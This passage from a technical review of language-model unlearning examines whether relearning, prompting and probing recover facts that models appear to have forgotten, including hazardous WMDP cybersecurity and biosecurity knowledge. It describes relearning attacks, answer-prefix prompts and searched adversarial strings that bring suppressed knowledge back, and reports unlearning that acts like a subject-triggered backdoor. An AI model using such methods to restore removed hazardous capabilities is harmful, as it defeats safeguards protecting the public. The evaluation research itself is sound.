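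The methods might have failed only because they had to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. To check this, Deeb and Roger made the unlearning stronger and allowed more damage to that knowledge. On Years, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the dates.

Guo and colleagues' results on Years follow the same pattern, with one exception:

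| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.9% | 50.6% |
| Gradient difference | 25.9% | 68.3% |
| RMU | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| Training on false statements | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| NPO | 26.5% | 67.7% |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 25.9% | 36.0% |

Five of the six models scored about as well as guessing after unlearning, yet their scores after retraining ranged from 36.0% to 68.3%. A model's score after unlearning is therefore almost no help in predicting its score after retraining. The model trained on false statements scored below 25%. This may be a mild case of the problem with the WHO question, where avoiding the right answer requires some knowledge of it.

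Guo and colleagues based the last method on the idea that unlearning often changes only a few layers, which then hide knowledge that remains in the others. The method moves blocks of layers from the unlearned model into a copy of the original and continues the unlearning there, away from the layers that hide the knowledge. The 36.0% result is much better than the others but still above chance.

All these results depend on the training facts being no help with the test questions. For Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger checked this by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected by chance. They reported the best result from a range of training runs, which tends to favour lucky runs, so the true figure could well be closer to 25%.

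They could not run the same check on the other sets, because Llama 3 had already learned those facts. Retraining on those sets might therefore teach a model to use clues in how the questions are written. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked for such clues in the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Among the questions on which retraining had raised accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. Some of the apparent recovery on that set may therefore be better guessing. Option length can't help with Years, where every option is a four-digit year, and recovery there was just as strong.

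### Why training on some facts brings back others

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that unlearning adds a single inhibitor, shared by all the removed facts, that blocks answers in certain contexts. Fine-tuning on a few of those facts would switch the inhibitor off, so the others would return as well.

Sondej and Yang think the cause is damage to general knowledge. A model can become less likely to finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways, such as losing the fact itself or losing the concept of a capital. In their measurements on a small Llama model, unlearning the sentence about Paris also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. If unlearning mostly breaks such shared concepts, then the specific facts were never removed, and retraining on other facts can repair the concepts.

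They argue that this explains Deeb and Roger's results, because allowing a 5% drop in accuracy on retained material also allows a lot of shared damage. In 50 runs of their own, they recorded how far unlearning had got when the model's prediction error on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining usually reversed the unlearning that happened after that point, but not before it. The comparison with Deeb and Roger's limit is rough, since accuracy and prediction error are measured on different scales.

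In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused the test and traced the effect in the model's activations. They found that a few directions account for most of the variation in activations between texts, and that these directions tend to reflect features many texts share. Unlearning mostly changed activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes in directions with little variation were much more likely to last.

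Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive that the share of a change that retraining reverses is roughly

1 − exp(−*c* σ² *T*),

where σ² is how much activations vary in that direction, *T* here is the amount of retraining and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ²*T* is 3 for a major direction, retraining undoes 95% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3% in the same time. Their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore tries to make its changes in the minor directions.

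This account fits well with Sondej and Yang's idea about shared concepts, but Xiao and colleagues' results don't support a strict 0.1% limit. On Years, they combined RMU with Sondej and Yang's technique for filtering out shared features. The model's prediction error on ordinary text rose by about 10%, and its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 57.1%. But after retraining, its accuracy on the held-out dates was only 37.4%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary RMU. So which features the unlearning changes seems to matter more than whether the total damage stays below a fixed threshold.

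### Facts from original training and facts added later

On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and training on false statements. A model that stored almost every birthday before unlearning and none afterwards would have a recovery rate of roughly 25% to 31%, so these two methods appear to have removed nearly everything the test could detect.

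Deeb and Roger first reported the opposite. In the original version of the set, some names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining brought the birthdays back. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, the researchers replaced them and reran the experiments. The results for the other three sets did not change.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easier to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more reliable than it is. Many benchmarks work this way, including TOFU, which uses facts about fictional authors. Deeb and Roger recommend also testing on knowledge from the model's original training.

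Their evidence for this is a single set of facts, the birthdays, which differ from the other sets in two ways because they were invented as well as fine-tuned. Another reader of Roger's post suggested that random facts are easier to remove because a model has to memorize each one in isolation. The reply was that the dates in Years are also quite isolated, so on this theory they should have been harder to recover than the MMLU and WMDP answers, but they weren't.

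Two later studies have results consistent with Deeb and Roger's. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared ordinary unlearning methods with knowledge editing, which alters specific facts in a model. Unlearning seemed to work better on facts learned during fine-tuning, while editing seemed to work better on facts from original training.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that take both images and text. The invented material had been added by fine-tuning. With NPO, performance on the invented material collapsed during the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real faces and landmarks declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others badly damaged the model. Because the invented material was also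 the fine-tuned material, these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two. They also measure how fast the model stops answering, which the Years results show is a poor guide to what it retains.

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If a model learned something by fine-tuning, there is always a solution that costs nothing: go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For knowledge from original training, they show that under certain assumptions the model's score on other knowledge must fall by at least

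μγ² / (2*K*²) − ε₀γ / *K*.

Here γ is how far the score on the unwanted knowledge must fall, and *K* is the most that score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move by at least γ / *K*. The number μ sets how fast the damage grows with that distance, and ε₀ limits how much a small change could improve the other knowledge. With γ = 0.5, *K* = 1, μ = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.02, the minimum loss is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

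The argument depends on the assumption that moving the weights in any direction brings a growing penalty, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. It also shows only that a solution with no penalty exists for fine-tuned facts, and an unlearning method without the earlier weights may not find it.

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuned facts can survive too. Klochkov's model had been fine-tuned on the BBC articles that it seemed to lose and then recovered. Guo and colleagues also had trouble removing the random birthdays. Their Llama model answered 99.3% of them correctly at the start. Gradient ascent cut this to 23.5%, but retraining raised it to 87.2%. Accuracy after retraining was 80.2% for gradient difference and 73.8% for training on false statements. Deeb and Roger had recovered almost nothing with these last two methods.

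Part of the disagreement may come from how aggressively each team unlearned the facts. Guo and colleagues' models still got more than 60% of the birthdays right after unlearning with these two methods, so much of the knowledge was left to find. That can't explain the result for gradient ascent, where accuracy had fallen to chance before the retraining. Facts added by fine-tuning are probably often easier to remove, but it isn't safe to assume so for every method.

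### Facts without skills

Deeb and Roger cut the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 so that the remaining facts would be independent. They removed near-duplicates, as well as questions that test a skill, because skill questions tend to share a template and rely on similar facts. They filtered aggressively on purpose, and most of the questions they removed would have been fine to keep.

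The test had to leave out skills, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can still reason in the removed subject. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose the ability to solve quadratic equations. If a tester retrains the model on half of a set of equations, it should do better on the other half even if the unlearning was perfect, because practice on some equations teaches the method for all of them. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that their test can't cover for this reason.

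In his post, Roger is more optimistic that the approach could extend to skills. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, for example, and a developer could try to remove that knowledge piece by piece, as with other facts. A reader replied that models may store skills and arbitrary facts differently, so methods that work on one may not work on the other. Neither reports an experiment on this.

Some MMLU questions involve problem solving, but Deeb and Roger report one score for the whole set, so their 88% mostly measures recall of separate facts. It doesn't show whether a model that recovers the facts can also combine them, or whether a model that fails to recover them has lost the skills it used with them.

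### Comparing methods at equal forget accuracy

Guo and colleagues measure how well an unlearning method resists retraining by subtracting the accuracy after unlearning from the accuracy after retraining, and treat a smaller difference as better. On Random Birthdays, NPO and their own method tie at 7.0 points, but retraining raised accuracy from 71.3% to 78.3% for NPO and from 36.9% to 43.9% for their method. NPO's difference was small because it had removed so little.

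Xiao and colleagues' results on Years contain more examples. They report the average probability the model gives to the right option, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Guo and colleagues' percentages. SAM, which appears in two of these rows, is a training technique meant to make unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Difference |
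|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 | 64.0 | 18.0 |
| Gradient ascent with SAM | 25.8 | 63.7 | 37.9 |
| Sondej and Yang's method | 32.7 | 39.4 | 6.7 |
| Sondej and Yang's method with SAM | 26.6 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

The difference makes SAM look harmful in both pairs, even though the two gradient-ascent models ended up with almost the same knowledge of the dates and SAM slightly improved the final result for Sondej and Yang's method. Accuracy after retraining is a better guide to what the model retained, but it doesn't show which method is more robust, because one method may have been run for longer or have done more damage to the model.

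Xiao and colleagues therefore compared models that had forgotten equally well by the ordinary test. They took Sondej and Yang's method with and without MCU, saved a checkpoint after each pass through the unlearning data, and retrained every checkpoint separately. Then they picked pairs with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set and about the same prediction error on ordinary text. They did this for the two hazardous subjects but not for Years:

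| Subject | MCU added? | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | no | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| | yes | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biosecurity | no | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| | yes | 22.8 | 25.4 |

The starting points match, so the lower scores after retraining can't come from a head start on the ordinary test. Matching them is clearly better than comparing differences, and other researchers could easily do the same.

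The evidence for MCU itself is less certain. The held-out groups contain only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biosecurity questions, so the 4.2-point gap on biosecurity is little more than one question. All four models also scored slightly below chance before the retraining. At that level, further unlearning barely changes the score, so two models can have the same score even though one has had much more unlearning. The cybersecurity model with MCU had more than twice as many unlearning steps as the model it was compared with, and the biosecurity model with MCU had 50% more. Matching the models at a higher accuracy, such as 40%, would reduce this problem.

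A score near chance after retraining also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, changes in minor directions last because retraining reverses them slowly, so enough retraining would reverse them all. They also argue that this won't happen in practice, because different training facts pull the minor directions in different ways and the effects cancel out. But that argument only explains why this kind of retraining fails to recover the knowledge, while Deeb and Roger's definition requires the weights to contain no information about the answers, however someone tries to extract it.

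## Whether relearning recovers knowledge or teaches it again

Deeb and Roger could count a correct answer after retraining as retained knowledge because the facts they retrained the model on were no help in answering the test questions. Many other relearning tests use material from the removed subject, which might teach the model some of the answers. A higher score could then mean that the model recovered old knowledge or learned it again.

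### A page of facts and a memorized novel

In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out the possibility that relearning teaches the knowledge again. They used relearning text that did not contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 until it had memorized an eight-paragraph excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then made it unlearn the excerpt with gradient ascent, NPO or a related method. For the relearning text, they had a GPT model write general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, such as their birthdays, wands and family backgrounds. This text included none of the excerpt. They tested the model on 15 passages of 80 words from the excerpt, giving it the first half of each and using ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the second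 half.

Unlearning sharply reduced the overlap with the novel, and fine-tuning on the facts restored much of it, especially after gradient ascent and NPO. One prompt ended mid-sentence, in a description of owls carrying letters from Harry's friends. The relearned model finished the sentence with the novel's next 18 words exactly. For another prompt, its continuation was wrong but used memorized text from elsewhere in the excerpt.

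Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 2, which had not memorized the excerpt, to check that the facts had not taught the unlearned model these passages. The ordinary model's ROUGE-L was 0.145 before this training and 0.141 after it, so the unlearned model must have kept the wording in its weights. But this evidence is limited to one excerpt that the model had memorized shortly before, and it concerns wording rather than the ability to use what the book says.

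In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues made the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of the invented authors from TOFU, then fine-tuned it on text that named only one book by each. They counted a success if the model could name another. It succeeded in 40% of cases after 30 training steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the authors scored 0% after the same fine-tuning.

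The relearning text mentioned one author's *Promise by the Seine* but not the same author's *Le Petit Sultan*. Asked for the missing title after 15 steps of relearning, the model wrote about French cooking. It gave the right title after 30 steps, but after 48 it invented *Promise by the River Algiers*, apparently because it had begun to copy the relearning text too closely.

The researchers also deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from one of the novels and fine-tuned an unlearned model on the rest. Before this training, when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". After 400 steps it answered "Hermione Granger", a name it could not have learned from the edited text. After 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge".

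Other work from 2024 found that fine-tuning on very few examples could restore most of an unlearned model's score in a hazardous subject.

### Three objections to the tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that results like these often fail to show what a model retained, because some tests put new information into the model, the outcome depends on the task, and some gains come from accidental patterns in the questions.

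Even a prompt can carry new information into a model. In one earlier study, researchers had a program search for a string of 100 tokens that would help an unlearned model answer questions when placed before each one. With the string, the model got about 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions right. Choosing one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimated that the correct answers contained about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits of information. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could have contained all the answers the model got right.

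This calculation shows only that the string had enough room for the answers. The program searched using only a few of the questions, so it is hard to see how it could have put the answers to the others into the string without getting them from the model.

Feng and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized the answers, then used this copy to find a string. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8% when they placed the string before the same questions. They took this as a sign that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string might also have helped the original model use knowledge it already contained. A string found with the original model would have been a useful comparison.

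How much accuracy an unlearned model regains after fine-tuning can depend on how the test is scored. Testers commonly score multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. If the options for an author's birthplace are "A. Oslo" and "B. Bergen", they can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A and B, or to the words "Oslo" and "Bergen". Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and found that they tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by letters, but not when scored by the text of the answers. The shortfall was clearest for NPO. The searched-for string showed a similar gap, with 53.9% by letters but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

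Hu and colleagues had seen the same thing in a model unlearned with RMU. Relearning raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original model's 51.8%. Its written answers barely improved, from 1.9 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.9 for the original model.

These results show that testing in a single format is not enough to judge an unlearning method. They don't rule out that the recovered multiple-choice answers reflect real knowledge. A model that picks the right letter far more often than chance must have got the information from somewhere, even if it cannot write the answer out.

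**Accidental patterns.** The third objection is the most relevant to relearning. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of the authors to recover, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly.

The fine-tuning must have caused the gain, but not necessarily by teaching the model about the authors. The model might have got better at answering multiple-choice questions, or learned which options GPT-4 tends to write as correct. Some answers are also easy to infer from a name. With ten questions per author, the training questions could also help with the test questions unless each author's questions were all on the same side of the split. Any of these would raise an unlearned model's score too, and a tester without a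 reference model would mistake the rise for recovery.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little information to the model as possible. *Downstream task awareness* means it should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. They recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test can inject, and report results for several formats.

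They also suggest using tests of memorization as a strict standard of evidence. One such test searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text, then divides the length of the text by the length of the prompt. If a five-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio is 4, and a ratio above 1 suggests that most of the sentence came from the model. Feng and colleagues report that earlier work with this test found the same ratio for Harry Potter material before and after Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning. A high ratio is strong evidence that the text is still in the model, but a low one is inconclusive.

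The critique is much stronger against multiple-choice tests with no reference model than against Hu and colleagues' experiments. A model might learn to guess among four options from a few hundred examples, but it is very unlikely to guess *Le Petit Sultan*, and the reference model never produced it.

### Sentence form instead of topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, agree that unlearned models keep the old knowledge but dispute why it comes back. Hu and colleagues' explanation was that related content triggers recovery of the knowledge. A later benchmark from some of the same researchers seemed to confirm this. It sorted relearning texts by topic, and those on the closest topics restored the most.

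Yoon and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. Larger sets of text gave the model more training, and scores rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the tester stopped. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best score for each, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum", the garbled Latin that designers use as filler, restored about as much as passages about Harry.

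They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To measure it, they counted the smallest number *d* of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer sentence).

The phrases "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" have 12 characters each, and four substitutions turn one into the other, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12 = 0.67.

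In the main experiment, Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tested it on questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as what genre they write in. A second set contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost identically to the test questions. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

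The table shows how often the full name came back in one set of results:

| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, name questions | Reference model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

With at most ten authors to name, the difference between 70% and 80% means little, but both are clearly different from 0%. The first set's failure is striking because its questions contain the authors' names. One question asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City, yet the model could not name the author born there.

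Yoon and colleagues think the cause is how unlearning treats repeated wording. The questions about names all look alike, and most of their answers start with some version of "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made these stock words improbable much faster than it did the names. Fine-tuning on other answers of the same kind makes the stock words likely again, and the model then produces the names.

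They tested this without further training by giving an unlearned model the question and the opening of the answer, up to the word before the name. The model produced the right name about 90% of the time. The opening only repeats details from the question, so the model could not have learned the name from it. This is some of the best evidence in the dispute that an unlearned model can retain knowledge it no longer outputs, and it satisfies Feng and colleagues' first principle almost perfectly.

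The researchers then repeated the comparison with knowledge the model had gained in its original training. They made Llama 2 unlearn Harry Potter trivia and tested it on ten similarly worded questions, such as when Harry's birthday is. Their text on the related topic was essentially the same page of facts that had restored the novel's wording in Hu and colleagues' experiment. It had little effect here, although it at least partly answers five of the ten questions. Questions in the same form about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins's birthday is, restored much more, in some cases beyond the level before unlearning.

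Recovery alone can't explain a score above the original level. The Llama 2 model in this experiment was not the chat version, so training on questions and answers may have taught it to answer in a way that the judge, GPT-4o, rated more highly. Giving the original model the same training would have shown how much of the gain came from learning to answer in that way.

One of Hu and colleagues' own experiments also fits the new explanation. They had a model memorize lists of common English first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn lists of male names. Next they fine-tuned it on different kinds of text, none of which included the pair, and measured how often "Anthony Mark" returned:

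| Relearning text | Pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that related text works better. But a list of female names resembles a list of male names in form as well as topic, and the Japanese text did no better than gibberish even though it contained "Anthony".

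Topic may still contribute. The name questions that worked so well for TOFU are related to the test because they also concern fictional authors. Form does not explain everything, because the three Harry Potter relearning sets, including the filler, are almost equally similar to the forget set (0.18 to 0.19).

If anything, the finding strengthens Hu and colleagues' main conclusion, because questions about other authors are even less likely to teach the missing names than text about the same authors. But it changes what a failed relearning test means. A tester who fine-tuned the TOFU model only on text about the same authors would have seen 0% and might have concluded that the names were gone. Feng and colleagues had similarly found that relearning tended to need less data when that data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester may therefore have to know how the developer carried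 out the unlearning.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues also propose rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, no names came back when they fine-tuned the model on name questions about other authors. Supplying the start of the answer did not bring them back either. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. These are good results, but the relearning questions still had the old uniform wording, and their similarity to the forget set had fallen from 0.45 to 0.22. The researchers say this makes them a weaker test. Relearning questions with the same variety of wording would have been fairer.

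### Separating recovery from teaching

The most direct way to find out what the fine-tuning taught is to apply it to a reference model too. In the experiments with book titles and full names, the reference model stayed at 0%, so the whole gain in the unlearned model is evidence of retained knowledge.

The reference score will not always stay the same. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies a relearning test to knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as numbers that a program can use to predict missing links between things.

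The reference model in this test also recovered some of the removed facts when it was fine-tuned, because the remaining facts help to predict them. A tester therefore has to measure the reference model again after fine-tuning.

Suppose relearning raises an unlearned model from 25% to 70% and a reference model from 25% to 40%. Learning from the data and practice at the test can account for about 15 points of the unlearned model's gain. The other 30 points are evidence of retained knowledge. *When Forgotten Facts Return* describes a similar standard from research on image models, in which an unlearned model passes if it does no better than a reference model after the same relearning.

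This comparison also addresses the problem in Klochkov's experiment, where fine-tuning might have repaired a damaged ability to answer questions. Repair could bring an unlearned model up to the reference model's level, but the unlearned model shouldn't go far beyond that level unless it also retained some knowledge.

The comparison fails if the fine-tuning damages the reference model. *UnAct* (2026), a paper on unlearning in image classifiers, fine-tunes models on pictures from the removed class mixed with others. In one setting, the reference model's accuracy on the classes it was supposed to know fell to between 4.4% and 40.6%, so *UnAct* draws no conclusion from it. A low score on the removed class would have shown only that the model had stopped working.

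For knowledge from original training, there is usually no reference model unless a developer has trained one on data with the subject filtered out. Without one, the tester can use generic text for relearning, which has little to do with the subject and so can't teach much of it.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* used this approach on ordinary biology. Its authors made two models unlearn Wikipedia's biology articles, using RMU and LLMU, a form of gradient ascent that also tries to preserve the model's other behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on a general collection of web pages. These are the scores on biology exam questions:

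| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After generic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

The scores after unlearning are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often gave no usable answer. Zephyr with LLMU answered only about one question in six, but got 47% of those right. Much of what the models regained by training on the web pages was probably the habit of answering. The pages surely included some biology, but too little to teach a model most of an exam in a short training run, and in most cases a tenth of that training was enough, so the knowledge must have been there already.

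Training on generic text is an informative control only if it restores the score, because reteaching is then a poor explanation. If generic text restores nothing and text on the subject restores a lot, the subject text may have taught the model the answers, or it may just have been closer in form to what the model unlearned. Only a comparison with a reference model can distinguish these two explanations.

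### Why speed has no natural threshold

Some researchers measure how quickly a model relearns instead of how much it recovers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers, that testers should consider how easily a model relearns with minimal guidance as well as its current scores. The idea is reasonable, but it is hard to decide how slowly a model must relearn before the knowledge counts as removed.

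Any capable model, even one that never knew a fact, will learn it after seeing it often enough. Relearning time is therefore always finite, and no number of steps marks the point where knowledge is gone. Researchers have to choose what level of performance counts as relearned. *Fast-NTK* (2023) counts passes through the forget set until the training loss, a measure of prediction error, falls below 0.05. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that relearn a language, counts steps to an "arbitrary accuracy threshold".

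The choice of target loss can change how much faster an unlearned model seems to relearn than a reference model. Suppose the unlearned model starts with a loss of 2, the reference model starts with a loss of 4, and each training step cuts the loss by 10%. With a target of 1, the unlearned model needs about 7 steps and the reference model about 13, so the unlearned model seems to relearn about twice as fast. With a target of 0.05, the same models need about 35 and 42 steps, and the difference looks small.

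The size of the training steps also matters, so *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports its measure of delay for several step sizes. More training does not always increase recovery. Hu and colleagues' model named the missing books less often after 60 steps than after 30, so a tester who checked only at the end would have underestimated what it retained.

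To interpret relearning accuracy, we need a reference model for comparison. In *UnAct*, accuracy on the removed class after five steps of relearning was 87.3% for one unlearning method, 33.6% for another and 0.0% for the reference model. Both methods had clearly left some knowledge of the class in place, although the second looks much better than the first. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) plots the whole course of relearning alongside that of a reference model, and the two curves stayed close throughout for one version of NPO.

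An unlearned model may retain the knowledge even if it relearns no faster than the reference model. Unlearning can damage a model and slow its training, which could offset the speed advantage from retained knowledge. This risk is greatest when developers design a method to maximize relearning time, because they could do so by making the model harder to train without removing the knowledge from its weights.

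## What twenty-three unlearned models still contain

Relearning tests change the weights of the model under test, so a tester always has to ask what the extra training added. A tester can avoid this problem by leaving the weights alone and looking at the probabilities that an unlearned model already gives to right and wrong answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this approach on public checkpoints of models unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Shone and Dunlap, who did the study at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

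### Letters and full answers

The cybersecurity part of WMDP has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models answered with letters, as in the usual test, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the original model had got right.

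To choose a letter, a model has to recall the fact, match it to one of the options and produce that option's label. Unlearning can break any of these steps, and the letter score falls in every case. Some invented probabilities for the author born in Oslo show how the two ways of scoring can disagree:

| | Oslo | Bergen | Rome | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
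| Letter, after unlearning | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full answer, before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Full answer, after unlearning | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

After unlearning, the model picks the letter for Bergen and would almost never write "Oslo". But it still assigns "Oslo" six times the probability of "Bergen", the same ratio as before. Unlearning made all four answers a hundred times less probable but did not remove the information that distinguishes the right one from the others.

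Feng and colleagues had found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning, when answer letters showed more recovery than answer text. Neither format is always more sensitive, so a low score in one is weak evidence of removal until the tester has tried the other.

The answer-probability test meets Feng and colleagues' demand that a test should add as little information as possible, since it involves no training or specially designed prompt. However, the tester supplies the correct answer as one of the candidates, so the test shows only that a model can recognize the answer, not that it can produce the answer or use it to solve a problem.

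The cutoff also matters, because "most" only means more than half. Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 40 from knowledge and 20 from clues in the wording. A model that has lost all the knowledge can still use the clues to get those 20 right, and it will get about 10 of the other 40 right by chance. It would then rank the correct answer first on about 30 of the 60 questions, or 50%. A model at 55% might have kept almost nothing, while one at 90% must have kept a great deal, and both would count among the 14. A reference model's score on the same questions would show where to set the cutoff.

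The cutoff can also miss retained knowledge. 新智元 reports that models made with two unlearning methods ranked the correct answer first on only 32% to 47% of questions. When the researchers intervened in the models' internal activity, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. The cutoff therefore does not reliably divide the 23 models into 14 failures and nine successful removals.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

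Shone and Dunlap also compared the internals of the unlearned models with those of the originals to see how each kind of method had lowered the score. They found two general patterns.

In one group of methods, text about the removed subject, such as cybersecurity, disrupts the model's computation, while the model works normally on other text. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test belonged to this group.

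In the other pattern, the model seems to work out the answer as before, then suppress it in the last part of the computation. Gradient ascent and NPO both produced this pattern. The pattern fits multilingual experiments by Xiang and colleagues, in which unlearning left the early layers largely intact and mostly changed the later ones.

The design of the benchmark may encourage the first pattern. Developers unlearn a collection of documents, and testers then ask questions that do not appear in it. To lower the score, a method has to affect how the model handles any text on the subject, not just the sentences in the documents. It can do this by making the model respond to the subject as a whole, without changing any particular fact. That response would work much like the shared inhibitor that might explain Deeb and Roger's results.

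In the companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the same researchers switched off individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a language model, to see which ones it needs to recall ordinary facts. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model answer wrong, according to 新智元. When the researchers interfered with the neurons behind its recall of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

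Answering "Borges" is the sort of mistake we would expect from a model that lacks one fact but still has all the related ones. But in the 14 unlearned models, the preferred answer to most questions had not changed.

The companion post also suggests why precise removal is difficult. One neuron adds the word "John" both when the model recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it names a password-cracking tool. Disabling that neuron to remove the fact about the tool would probably damage the fact about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers can still read facts spread over many neurons, because the neurons involved in a fact generally represent related concepts. But removing a fact is harder than reading it when its neurons also contribute to other facts.

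### What a probe can show

Testers can also use probes to look for knowledge without changing the model. Probes of the Harry Potter model, for example, read many trivia answers about as well as probes of the original model did. A successful probe shows that a tester can get the information from the model's activity, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, because later steps in the computation may ignore it.

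Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) work through an extreme case in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix It* (not the paper by Wei and colleagues with the same main title). A language model's last step is to turn its internal activity into a score for every possible token, then convert the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

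Suppose "Oslo" has a score of 2 and "Bergen" a score of 1. If these are the only two tokens, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Now suppose the model's activity adds 5 to both scores whenever the author was born in Oslo. The scores become 7 and 6, but the probabilities don't change, so someone could learn the birthplace from the model's activity but not from its output.

The researchers turn this into two bounds. Let *S* be the meaning of the correct answer, *R* the model's activity, *C* the text it has read and *Z* the token it writes. They pick a direction in the activity along which a movement of one unit changes all the token scores by the same amount, to within ε. Under certain assumptions,

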